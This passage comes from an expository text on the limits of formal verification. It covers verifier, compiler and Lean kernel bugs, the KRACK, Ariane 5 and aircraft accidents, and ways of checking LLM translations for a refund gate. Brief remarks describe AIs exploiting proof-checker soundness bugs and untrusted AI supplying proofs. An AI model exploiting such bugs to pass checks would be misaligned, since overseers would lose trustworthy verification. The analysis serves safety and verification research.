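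The worst tool bug was in how IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, parsed the Dafny verifier's output. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary, which counted no errors, and then a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary and built the program as if it had passed verification. IronFleet's distribution also included a prover that crashed whenever it started because its libraries were incompatible, so the tools accepted any program.

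### Random programs and a verified compiler

Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). For that study, Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran it and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the others probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

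One of the 11 was the verified compiler CompCert. In its unproved front end, Yang and colleagues found six bugs that silently produced wrong code. The first involved the expression

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

CompCert compiled the C comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` to false. The comparison should be true for any x, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1 and C compares the two sides as signed numbers. If a compiler uses unsigned 32-bit numbers instead, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, which is greater than 1.

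CompCert's front end is a translation layer because it turns C text into the formal language in which the proof begins. The proved stages then preserved the meaning of a program that was already wrong, just as the refund solver derived a valid result from a cancellation that never happened.

Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field for that number can't hold values below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted this limit because its developers expected the assembler, which runs next, to reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so neither bug silently produced a wrong program.

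CompCert's proved core rearranges code to make it faster, and the parts of GCC and LLVM that do the same job contained 49 of GCC's 79 bugs and 75 of LLVM's 202. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in its core. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of C's rules for converting numbers, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer find wrong-code bugs in the development version.

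But part of the front end stayed outside the proof. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists it in CompCert's trusted base a decade later. Engineers can avoid some of the unproved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant control software that uses CompCert without its unproved extensions.

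### A verified compression library and an oversized file

In early 2026, AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker, and proved theorems about it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, presented the main theorem of this library, lean-zip, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). For all data d smaller than one gibibyte and every compression level k,

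decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

This equation would also hold for a library that left all data unchanged. The agents' library passed zlib's existing tests, which is separate evidence that it compresses data. The equation also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send some other file.

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack the library, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not stop early because the code appeared to be proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib attacks. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found no memory faults in the verified code. This is partly because the Lean language rules out many memory errors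 even in programs without theorems. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so the test did not check the equation directly.

The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. A ZIP archive includes a header that gives the size of each compressed file. Lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorems cover, requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's size. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes could crash the program.

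The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. On a 64-bit machine, sums start again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so if a header gave the size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 − 2⁶⁴ = 23 bytes

and then allowed the program to read far more than 23 bytes into that space. According to Lean's release notes (2026), version 4.29.1 reports an out-of-memory error instead.

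Readers disagreed about whether Gopinathan had found a bug in a verified program. Some objected that the title implied a flaw in the proof, although fixing both bugs would leave every theorem intact. Others replied that people run the whole program, and that the distinction matters little to someone whose data an attacker steals through the runtime. The objectors are right about the theorem, and Gopinathan agrees in the post that both bugs were outside the proofs. But the owner of a refund gate is in the same position as the program's user, because the airline loses the same money whichever component fails. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's developers, found the experience very similar to testing CompCert.

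A dispute over cryptographic software also concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries with formally verified parts, nine of them in unverified code. One involved the order in which different versions of the code stored the bytes of a number, and it caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The developer, Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs, answered that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) quotes and rejects that answer. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs over nine years in HACL\*, an older verified library.

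### When the proof checker is wrong

The runtime bug did not lead Lean to accept a false theorem, but a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the program that checks each step of a proof, can. Lean's developers fixed several such kernel bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 describe the fix of 22 July. A hostile program could exploit this bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted people.

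Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Gopinathan traced it to another kernel bug. When a definition had a parameter that it never used, the kernel could skip checking the expression supplied for that parameter. An invalid expression there led to a proof of `False`, and so of any statement. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the bug to prove that 0 = 1.

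This bug got past comparator, as Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 confirm. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the disproof exploited both the kernel bug and a different bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week before. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes an effort to prove this checker correct, which had exposed an earlier soundness bug.

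Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within about an hour of the report, then searched for more. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected comparator. The solvers that other verifiers rely on have similar faults. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which Dafny uses.

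In the bound on wrongful approvals, the bugs in these checkers add to P(O), the chance of an error outside the translation of a message or policy. A patch removes such a bug for every user, who can then recheck old proofs. An honest engineer is unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug, since Lean's ordinary interface rejects the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. The risk is greater if an untrusted AI supplies the proofs, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for proof-carrying code. De Moura expects more such cases because, in a comment that Brossard quotes, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

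Another Lean bug from 2026 is closer to a translation error. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Given an enormous starting position, the function returned nothing according to its logical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, which could be used to "prove" Fermat's theorem. The bug was not in the kernel. The proof relied on an option that accepts the compiled program's answers as true, which Lean lists as an extra assumption when a user checks what the proof assumes.

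### Parsers that come with proofs

Since so many faults are in code that reads input, an obvious response is to prove that code correct as well. *Language-theoretic security*, an approach to computer security, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. Designers write an exact grammar for the language, and a parser accepts or rejects each input in full before any other code acts on it. They also keep the grammar simple, because for some complex kinds of grammar no algorithm can always determine whether two parsers accept the same inputs.

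EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, generates parsers of this kind from a description of the format and proves them correct. Write *encode* for the function that turns a message m into bytes and *parse* for the function that reads them. One of the central properties is

parse(encode(m)) = m for every message m

Such a proof would have been impossible for the code that caused Verdi's injection bug. Verdi encoded the single request with the odd key (m₁) and the two separate requests (m₂) as the same bytes. *parse* can return only one result for those bytes, so the equation fails for m₁ or m₂. Putting a length in front of each argument makes the two encodings differ.

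Philipp describes a proved parser in a checker for logic problems. If b is the sequence of bytes in the input file and the checker accepts, the theorem guarantees that

there is a formula f with parse(b) = f, and f is unsatisfiable

The guarantee therefore starts from the file itself. It still depends on the grammar, which somebody has to review, and on the code that reports the result. In an earlier version, a checker whose two exit commands had been deliberately swapped passed verification, even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The AI agents that wrote the checker then extended the proof to prevent this. Other parsers in the project remain unproved, and no human has reviewed them.

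A grammar must also include the right conditions. A size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 is a well-formed number in a ZIP header, so a parser that checked only the form of each field would have let the lean-zip attack through. To prevent this, the grammar has to state that a file cannot be larger than the archive that contains it.

The connecting code in containment verification, which turns an AI's output into typed actions, is a good candidate for formal proof because its designers can choose an exact format for that output. A proved parser would never turn "480" into 4800, but it would not help if the AI had copied the wrong figure from the invoice.

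A customer's message has no *encode* function for a parser to reverse. A customer whose flight was cancelled and one who missed a flight because of traffic may both write, "my flight was a mess and I couldn't fly". No parser can tell from that sentence which of the two happened, for the same reason that no parser could repair Verdi's format. Many messages are clearer, but nobody has an exact grammar that assigns the right facts to every English sentence, so there is no specification to prove the extractor correct against. The airline could replace the message with a form that has a box for "the airline cancelled my flight". A proved parser could read the form correctly, but the gate would still depend on the customer ticking the right box.

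### From bug counts to failure rates

Bug counts from these audits are not failure rates. The count of sixteen bugs in three research systems depends on how long Fonseca and colleagues searched, where they looked and which systems they chose. They note that they may have missed bugs in other trusted parts because they focused on source code and specifications. The count also doesn't show how often each bug causes harm. One of Verdi's bugs could occur only if a server fell half a million requests behind, while another could occur whenever a request arrived in two pieces.

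The fuzzers saved four crashing inputs in about 106 million executions of lean-zip. This isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because fuzzers usually discard crashes that resemble earlier ones and choose inputs that no ordinary user would send. Anyone who has the 156-byte file can crash the unpatched program every time.

The absence of memory faults is equally hard to convert into a fault rate, because a fuzzer builds new inputs from old ones, so those executions weren't independent, and many of them tested the unverified archive code. If they had all been independent tests of the verified code, the result would put its fault rate below about one in 35 million with 95% confidence.

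The evidence about where the bugs were is stronger. In the distributed systems and in CompCert, the same people searched the proved and unproved parts with similar methods, and nearly all the faults they found were in the unproved parts. This is a good reason to test a gate's translation layer first. It does not give a value for P(F), because the audited programs read exact formats and their developers could fix each bug permanently, whereas a language model corrected on one misread complaint may still misread the next.

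## Accidents and security failures caused by a wrong model of the input

Audits found faults in Verdi and lean-zip, and accidents and working attacks have revealed other faults of this kind. In four well-documented cases, a system applied its rule as designed to a symbol that did not match the world. Of these systems, only the Wi-Fi protocol had been supported by mathematical proofs.

| Case | Rule | Symbol | State of the world | Assurance |
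|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi, 2017 | Encrypt each packet under the next number | The number is new for this key | The device had already used it with this key | Proofs |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Steer to correct the rocket's attitude | The bits describe the attitude | The bits were an error report | Tests and reviews |
| Airbus A320, 1993 | No lift-dumping or reverse thrust in flight | The aircraft is in flight | It was rolling along a wet runway | Certification |
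| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Push the nose down if it is too high | The nose is too high | A sensor was wrong | Certification |

### A Wi-Fi key that a device installed twice

A device joining a protected Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router. In this *four-way handshake*, both sides compute a new session key from a shared secret and two random numbers. After the third message, the device *installs* the key, meaning it starts using the key for encryption. The device also numbers the packets it sends, and restarts the numbering each time it installs a key.

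The encryption is safe only if the device never uses a number twice with the same key. From the key K and the packet number n, the device computes a string of bits s(K, n). It combines this string with the message m using ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

c = m ⊕ s(K, n)

If two messages go out under the same key and number, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions, and the string cancels out:

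c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows one of the messages can then read the other.

The handshake and the encryption each had a security proof. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves that the handshake keeps the session key private and that each side is who it claims to be. The encryption proof, from 2002, assumes that no nonce is used twice with the same key.

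Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes an attack called KRACK that defeats the combination:

1. The attacker relays messages between the device and the access point. This allows blocking and delaying messages, but not reading encrypted ones.
2. The device receives message 3, replies with message 4, installs the key and starts sending numbered packets.
3. The attacker blocks message 4. The access point has received no reply, so it sends message 3 again.
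4. The attacker passes the repeated message on. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.
5. The next packets reuse numbers that the device has already used with this key.

Radio noise that destroys message 4 can have the same effect with no attacker present.

Both theorems are true. The attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake. But the encryption theorem assumes a condition on packet numbers that the attack violates. Nobody had proved that the handshake preserves this condition, because the handshake model left out when a device installs a key. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the condition belonged to W, the assumptions about the world, although "the world" here was another part of the same Wi-Fi standard.

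A more detailed model would have exposed the problem. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which was enough to hide the attack. The proof left out the properties of the encryption layer. It modelled only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that it always rises, which is not true of devices that follow the standard. It also treated each protocol as a fixed sequence of messages, without the loops that let a device process message 3 again.

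Windows and iOS 10 were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they ignored repeats of message 3, in violation of the standard. Some Linux and Android devices were more vulnerable than the others. Their software cleared the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, so when message 3 arrived again, it installed a key made entirely of zeros. Vanhoef estimated that half of all Android phones had this flaw.

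Under the standard's new rule, a device must not reset a key's counters if it receives the key that is already installed. Within a year, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed this rule for the *group key*, which protects broadcasts to all devices on a network. They held back a message containing the current group key, waited for the network to replace that key, and then delivered the old message. Because the old key differed from the installed one, the device accepted it and reset the counter, which let them replay old broadcasts. The rule compared the received key only with the current key, but safety depended on whether the device had ever installed it.

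Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes the encryption, the counters, the repeated messages and the sleep mode that the second attack exploited. Without the patches, the model reproduces the attacks. With two of the patches that Vanhoef and Piessens proposed, an automated prover confirmed that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. The analysis took about 70 lemmas, and the hardest part was showing that the numbers used in encryption never repeat, which earlier proofs had neglected. The analysis doesn't settle whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall a group key, and it doesn't cover mistakes in individual products. Patched devices could still talk to unpatched ones, so nobody had to replace the protocol, but each vulnerable device needed its own update.

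### An Ariane 4 assumption on an Ariane 5 flight

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a calculation that the rocket did not need.

Two inertial reference units, one active and one in reserve, measured Ariane 5's attitude and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane models, this let the crew restart a countdown after a late hold without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the function, but the engineers kept it so the software would stay consistent with Ariane 4's.

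The function computed a value called BH, which depended on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of BH on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

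The conversion failed in the reserve unit about 37 seconds into the sequence, and its computer shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The active unit ran identical software and failed a moment later. It then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and air pressure tore it apart.

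Two translations went wrong here. A velocity-related quantity no longer fitted the format used to represent it, and a message that meant "this unit has failed" went into a calculation that required angles. Labelling error reports clearly would have prevented the false correction but would not have saved the mission, since by then both units had failed and the rocket had no guidance. The reserve unit protected against random hardware faults but not against a design error that both units shared.

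Engineers had checked the software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units through tests and reviews, without a formal proof. They had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification, and their full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. When investigators later ran the units' software with the trajectory from the actual flight, the failure recurred.

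A proof based on the same specification could have assumed that BH stays in range. The proof would then have been valid, and the rocket would still have crashed. After the accident, a team from the French research institute INRIA built a program to detect such overflows automatically, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019). Even a perfect warning about BH would have added nothing new, because the Ariane engineers already had the conversion on their list of seven. Their mistake was in the argument for dismissing it.

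The Board's 14 recommendations included switching off the alignment function at lift-off, checking the range of every variable, and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. The Board also wanted outside reviewers to judge the substance of arguments instead of confirming that the checks had been done. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error, which avoids a total loss of guidance but may leave the main computer acting on poor data.

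*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million more. According to FlightGlobal, the recovery programme eventually took $400 million from the budget for an improved engine, and the accident delayed the upgraded rocket by two years.

### A landing that did not count as one

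On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The pilots had been told to expect a crosswind, so they flew faster than usual and kept the right wing low. But the wind had shifted and was mostly behind them, which made the landing even faster. The right wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before the left ones.

An airliner must not deploy its ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift, while it is flying. Reverse thrust in flight is just as dangerous. In 1991 it had brought down a Lauda Air Boeing 767 and killed all 223 people on board. The A320 therefore inferred from its landing gear whether it was on the ground:

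- spoilers: at least 6.3 tonnes on each main leg, or wheels turning at more than 72 knots
- reverse thrust: at least 6.3 tonnes on each main leg

The load condition was false because the left landing gear was in the air. The wheels that had touched down were sliding on a film of water and turning too slowly to satisfy the other condition. The pilots had no way to override the logic. By the time the spoilers and reversers deployed, too little runway remained, and the aircraft ran off the end into an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died.

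This was a false refusal, and it did more harm than a refund gate's false refusals because no outcome was safe by default. Poland's accident investigators named the crew's decisions as the main cause and the braking logic as a contributing factor. The aircraft had been certified, and the logic did what its designers had specified. They had chosen two signs that usually accompany a landing, and both were missing on that runway.

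Airbus later lowered the required load to about 2 tonnes per leg. This helps when an aircraft comes down lightly on both legs, but a leg still in the air carries no load, so the change would not have removed most of the delay at Warsaw. Lowering the required load further would make it easier for a false reading in flight to release the spoilers.

### A single sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS. It moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. It operated only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

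On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane that MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to pull it up, until the aircraft hit the sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the readings from the two vanes differed by almost 60 degrees soon after take-off, and MCAS acted on the faulty one. The crashes killed 346 people.

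The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft without a mathematical proof of MCAS. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted command and counter it within seconds. But many other alarms were also sounding, partly because of the same false reading. A proof that MCAS follows its rule would have been correct on both flights.

In the version the FAA approved in 2020, the software compares the readings from the two vanes and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

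Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the aircraft has to fly without MCAS after one fails. Comparison also misses errors that the sensors share. On an Airbus A320 that crashed off Perpignan in 2008, water had frozen in two of the three angle-of-attack sensors and locked them in nearly the same position, so the flight computers rejected the third, which was working.

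### One accident and several diagnoses

A case report can prove that a mechanism is real. KRACK alone was enough to show that two proved components of a single standard can be unsafe together. Case reports can also show the order of events well. The Ariane investigators recovered both units, read their memories and reproduced the failure, which leaves little doubt about what happened.

These four cases can't show how common the mechanism is, because people investigate crashes and successful attacks but seldom report a misleading symbol that did no harm. The cases are also famous partly because they illustrate the problem so well. Only one of the four systems had been formally verified, so the cases can't show whether proofs make such failures rarer.

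A clean record is a poor guide to how often a system will fail once its inputs change. The calculation involving horizontal bias (BH) never failed on Ariane 4 because the rocket's trajectory kept BH within range, but it was bound to fail on the trajectory of the first Ariane 5. Similarly, researchers found no weakness in the Wi-Fi handshake for 14 years, although the flaw had been there from the start.

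People who agree on the sequence of events may still disagree about the cause. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed errors in the specification and design of the software. Le Lann used the Board's findings to argue that the software engineers were not at fault, and that the failure came from not capturing facts about the rocket and its environment before programming began. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, concluded that reusable software should state its assumptions as explicit, checkable conditions. Another version of their article, *Put it in the contract*, concedes that after-the-fact conclusions are risky but says that stating the assumptions this way would probably have prevented the crash. Meyer designed Eiffel, a programming language with such conditions built in. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* questions whether Eiffel or its method was necessary to avoid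 the failure.

The Board's claim that a ground test with realistic flight data would have exposed the error is the best supported of these, because the later simulation did expose it. A written condition on BH would have helped only if somebody had checked it against the new trajectory, or if the software had handled a violation better than by shutting down.

### Where the analogy with AI extractors breaks down

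The refund gate can fail in the same way as these systems. It would apply a correct rule to `airlineCancelled` when nobody had cancelled the flight, much as MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft whose nose was not too high. A second copy of the extractor would probably make the same mistake on the same message, just as Ariane's reserve unit failed in the same way as the main one. And a gate that an airline tested on last year's customers may be used with different customers, as the Ariane 4 software was used under different conditions on a new rocket.

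The analogy is weaker for repairs. After each accident, engineers could state the missing condition in a sentence and check it with a few lines of code. BH was one number with a known limit, and before the flight the engineers had listed all seven conversions at risk. No such check on a customer's message can rule out a misreading by the extractor, because the messages that cause misreadings have no common feature that anyone knows how to describe.

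KRACK suggests that errors can occur even when message formats are exactly specified. The protocol had a written standard and fixed message fields, yet the official fix failed against a slightly different attack.

In other respects the refund gate's task is easier. The gate can hold a doubtful payment for a day so that a person can review it, while Ariane's main computer had to act at once. The airline can also recover some mistaken refunds. These advantages come from the task, not the language model, so they disappear if the same kind of extractor supplies facts to a machine that cannot safely wait.

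## Ways of checking a translation and how well they work

An airline that can hold doubtful refunds for a day still has to identify them. Because no program can compare a formula directly with what a customer meant, the available methods compare it with a substitute, such as another model's translation or an English paraphrase of the formula. Each method misses errors that appear in both the formula and the substitute.

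### Three translations that have to agree

In the AWS system, three language models separately translate each question and answer. Suppose two of them translate a chatbot's reply as "if the airline cancelled, a refund is due" and the third as "if the flight left late, a refund is due". A solver calculates what share of the translations logically imply each version, which gives the first a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default the system requires 3/3, so it reports the reply as ambiguous and shows two translations and a situation in which they disagree.

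Bayless and colleagues tested this on 522 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 349 were correct. They made most of the 173 faulty answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. Nobody corrected the formal rules by hand. The published counts contain three decisions per answer, 1,566 in all. Soundness, as before, is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the system approves.

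| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Recall | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 213 | 21 | 98.7% | 20.3% | 9.0% |
| One translation | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Three language models judge the answer, all must agree | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 29.0% | 7.9% |

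Only the strictest setting reached the 99% target, and it rejected 84% of the correct answers. It also did not make approvals more trustworthy. Requiring agreement removed 9 of the 22 wrong approvals and 169 of the 332 right ones, so about the same share of approvals were wrong. Soundness rose mainly because the system approved fewer answers, since a system that approves nothing has a soundness of 100% under this definition.

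Agreement fails as a check when all three models make the same mistake. If the vocabulary has no symbol for a missed flight, all three may choose `airlineCancelled`, and the wrong translation gets full confidence. The three models also share one set of formal rules, so their agreement doesn't show whether those rules translate the policy correctly. The comparison adds 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average.

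### Into logic, back to English and into logic again

Round-trip checking needs only one model. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law:

1. A language model translates the legal rule x into a formula y.
2. In a separate call, it translates y into an English sentence x′ without seeing x.
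3. In a third call, it translates x′ into a second formula y′.
4. A solver searches for a situation in which y and y′ differ. If none exists, the rule passes.

When a rule fails, a language model compares all four texts and labels one translation as the first to go wrong. The system redoes that step and the ones after it, up to three times. As an independent check, the researchers used a much smaller language model to compare x with x′ and counted how often it classified them as contradictory or unrelated, which they call drift.

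| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

In all four cases, rules that passed drifted less often than rules that failed. The evidence is weak in places because only 11 to 26 rules failed in each case and the small model is unreliable on legal text. Amrollahi and colleagues report that about 16% of the rules that passed still drifted.

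A dropped condition can survive the whole trip. Suppose the policy is "refund the fare if the airline cancelled the flight and the customer did not accept another one", and the first translation omits the second condition:

`airlineCancelled → refundDue`

The model correctly describes this formula as "if the airline cancelled the flight, a refund is due". It then translates that sentence into the same formula, so the rule passes. The gate will refund customers who accepted another flight.

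This weakness is built into the test. If T₂ and T₃ stand for the second and third translations, the solver compares y with

y′ = T₃(T₂(y))

and x appears nowhere in the comparison. If T₂ and T₃ were perfect, every rule would pass, however badly the first step had mistranslated it. The test gives evidence about the first step only because a rule that is hard to translate once is usually hard to translate again. The 26 rules that no method of repair could fix are of this kind. They include exceptions, nested conditions, limits that depend on another quantity, and concepts missing from the vocabulary.

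Repair can also raise the pass rate without improving the rule. More than half of Claude's repairs were to the third translation, so they rewrote y′ and left y, the formula that a gate would enforce, unchanged. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, mostly because the researchers had told it to examine the steps in order. When they removed that instruction, the share dropped to 9%. Having Claude diagnose GPT-5.2's failures raised GPT-5.2's final pass rates to 90.7% and 94.7%.

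Translators of human languages have known for years that translating a text back into its original language can fail to reveal errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking multilingual manuals for farm machinery, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back into perfect English.

### A judge that compares the rule with its sentence

The obvious way to check a translation is to paraphrase it in English and compare the paraphrase with the original text. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) does this for rules about who may read or change which records. A language model fills in a fixed template for each sentence of a requirements document, and ordinary code turns each resulting rule back into an English sentence. A language model then reads that sentence, the original sentence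 and the two sentences before the original, and decides whether the original states the rule.

To test the judge, the researchers inserted 650 errors into existing sets of rules. The judge caught 94.6% of them. Its detection rate was lowest for wrong actions, at 86.7%, and highest for permissions changed to prohibitions or the reverse, at 100%. In 120 cases the altered rule covered too much, such as a patient's whole record instead of the medical identifier. The judge caught 90.8% of these, while structural checks, which examine only whether the rules are well formed, caught 9.2%. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct permissions. It also flagged 15 of 58 supposedly correct obligations, but many of those flags seem to reflect real mistakes in the reference rules, a problem also seen in the audit of FOLIO and MALLS.

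The extractor's own mistakes were harder to catch than the inserted ones. The extractor made errors on 31 of 714 sentences, and the complete check found 26 of them. In 18 of the 31, the extractor recorded that an item belongs to the system but left out the permission or duty, so the judge had no rule to examine. The check found 17 of these, mostly because ordinary code looks for wordings such as "may", "must" and "is presented with". It found nine of the other 13 errors.

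Three of the four errors the judge missed were lost conditions, and the extractor had lost only four conditions in total. This is probably because the judge checks whether the text supports the rule, not whether the rule includes everything in the text. If a sentence allows students to register until a deadline and the rule leaves out the deadline, the sentence still supports the rule in a sense. But a gate applying that rule would let students register after the deadline, which is a false permit. None of the 650 inserted errors was a lost condition, so the 94.6% doesn't measure how well the judge finds them.

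In these tests the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, was both the extractor and the judge, and a model that misreads a sentence once may misread it again when judging. Habib and colleagues therefore repeated the check with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family. It found 24 of the 31 errors, and both judges missed the same four. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared only about one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some sentences are difficult for both models, and that changing the judge only partly solves the problem.

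A judge that knows what a formula is supposed to mean may read that meaning into it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *claimcheck* with 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements, a third of which contained harmless rewrites of correct statements. In one faulty pair, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal version removed the last. A model that had not seen the requirement described the formal version as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the judge noticed that this differed from the requirement.

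Each method's score is the average of the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. The two-step method scored between 87.9 and 93.1 across four formal languages. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6 and 84.0. Telling it which rewrites are harmless and which mistakes to look for raised its score by 3 to 5 points. Letting the first model in the two-step method see the requirement lowered that method's score by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

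Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful statements. On statements in Lean, the two-step method rejected 88.4% of the faulty ones, compared with 95.9% for the better-informed single model. That would be a bad trade if false permits are the main worry. The advantage may also disappear as models improve. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal text, the gain was up to 27 points for the weakest judge and zero for the strongest.

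Finding conditions lost in translation requires comparing the original and the paraphrase in both directions. In *Monty*, a tool for translating programmers' English comments into checks on their code, the judge looks for every clause of the original in the English paraphrase of the translation, and for every clause of the paraphrase in the original. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a comment about inserting an item into a list. One candidate translation excluded insertion at the end of the list, and the judge marked it down. Another would crash if the inserted item was empty, but it got a perfect score because neither the comment nor the paraphrase mentioned empty items. Running the code on test inputs exposed this error.

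Liu and colleagues tested the whole procedure with a fairly small model. On one dataset, 91.6% of the translations the procedure returned were correct, compared with 75% when the model worked alone. On a second dataset, the figures were 85% and 64%. If two plausible translations remain, Monty finds a concrete case that distinguishes them and asks the programmer which outcome they want. In the experiments, a program that knew the right answer replied in place of the programmer, so the results don't show how often people would choose correctly.

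### How much a person still has to read

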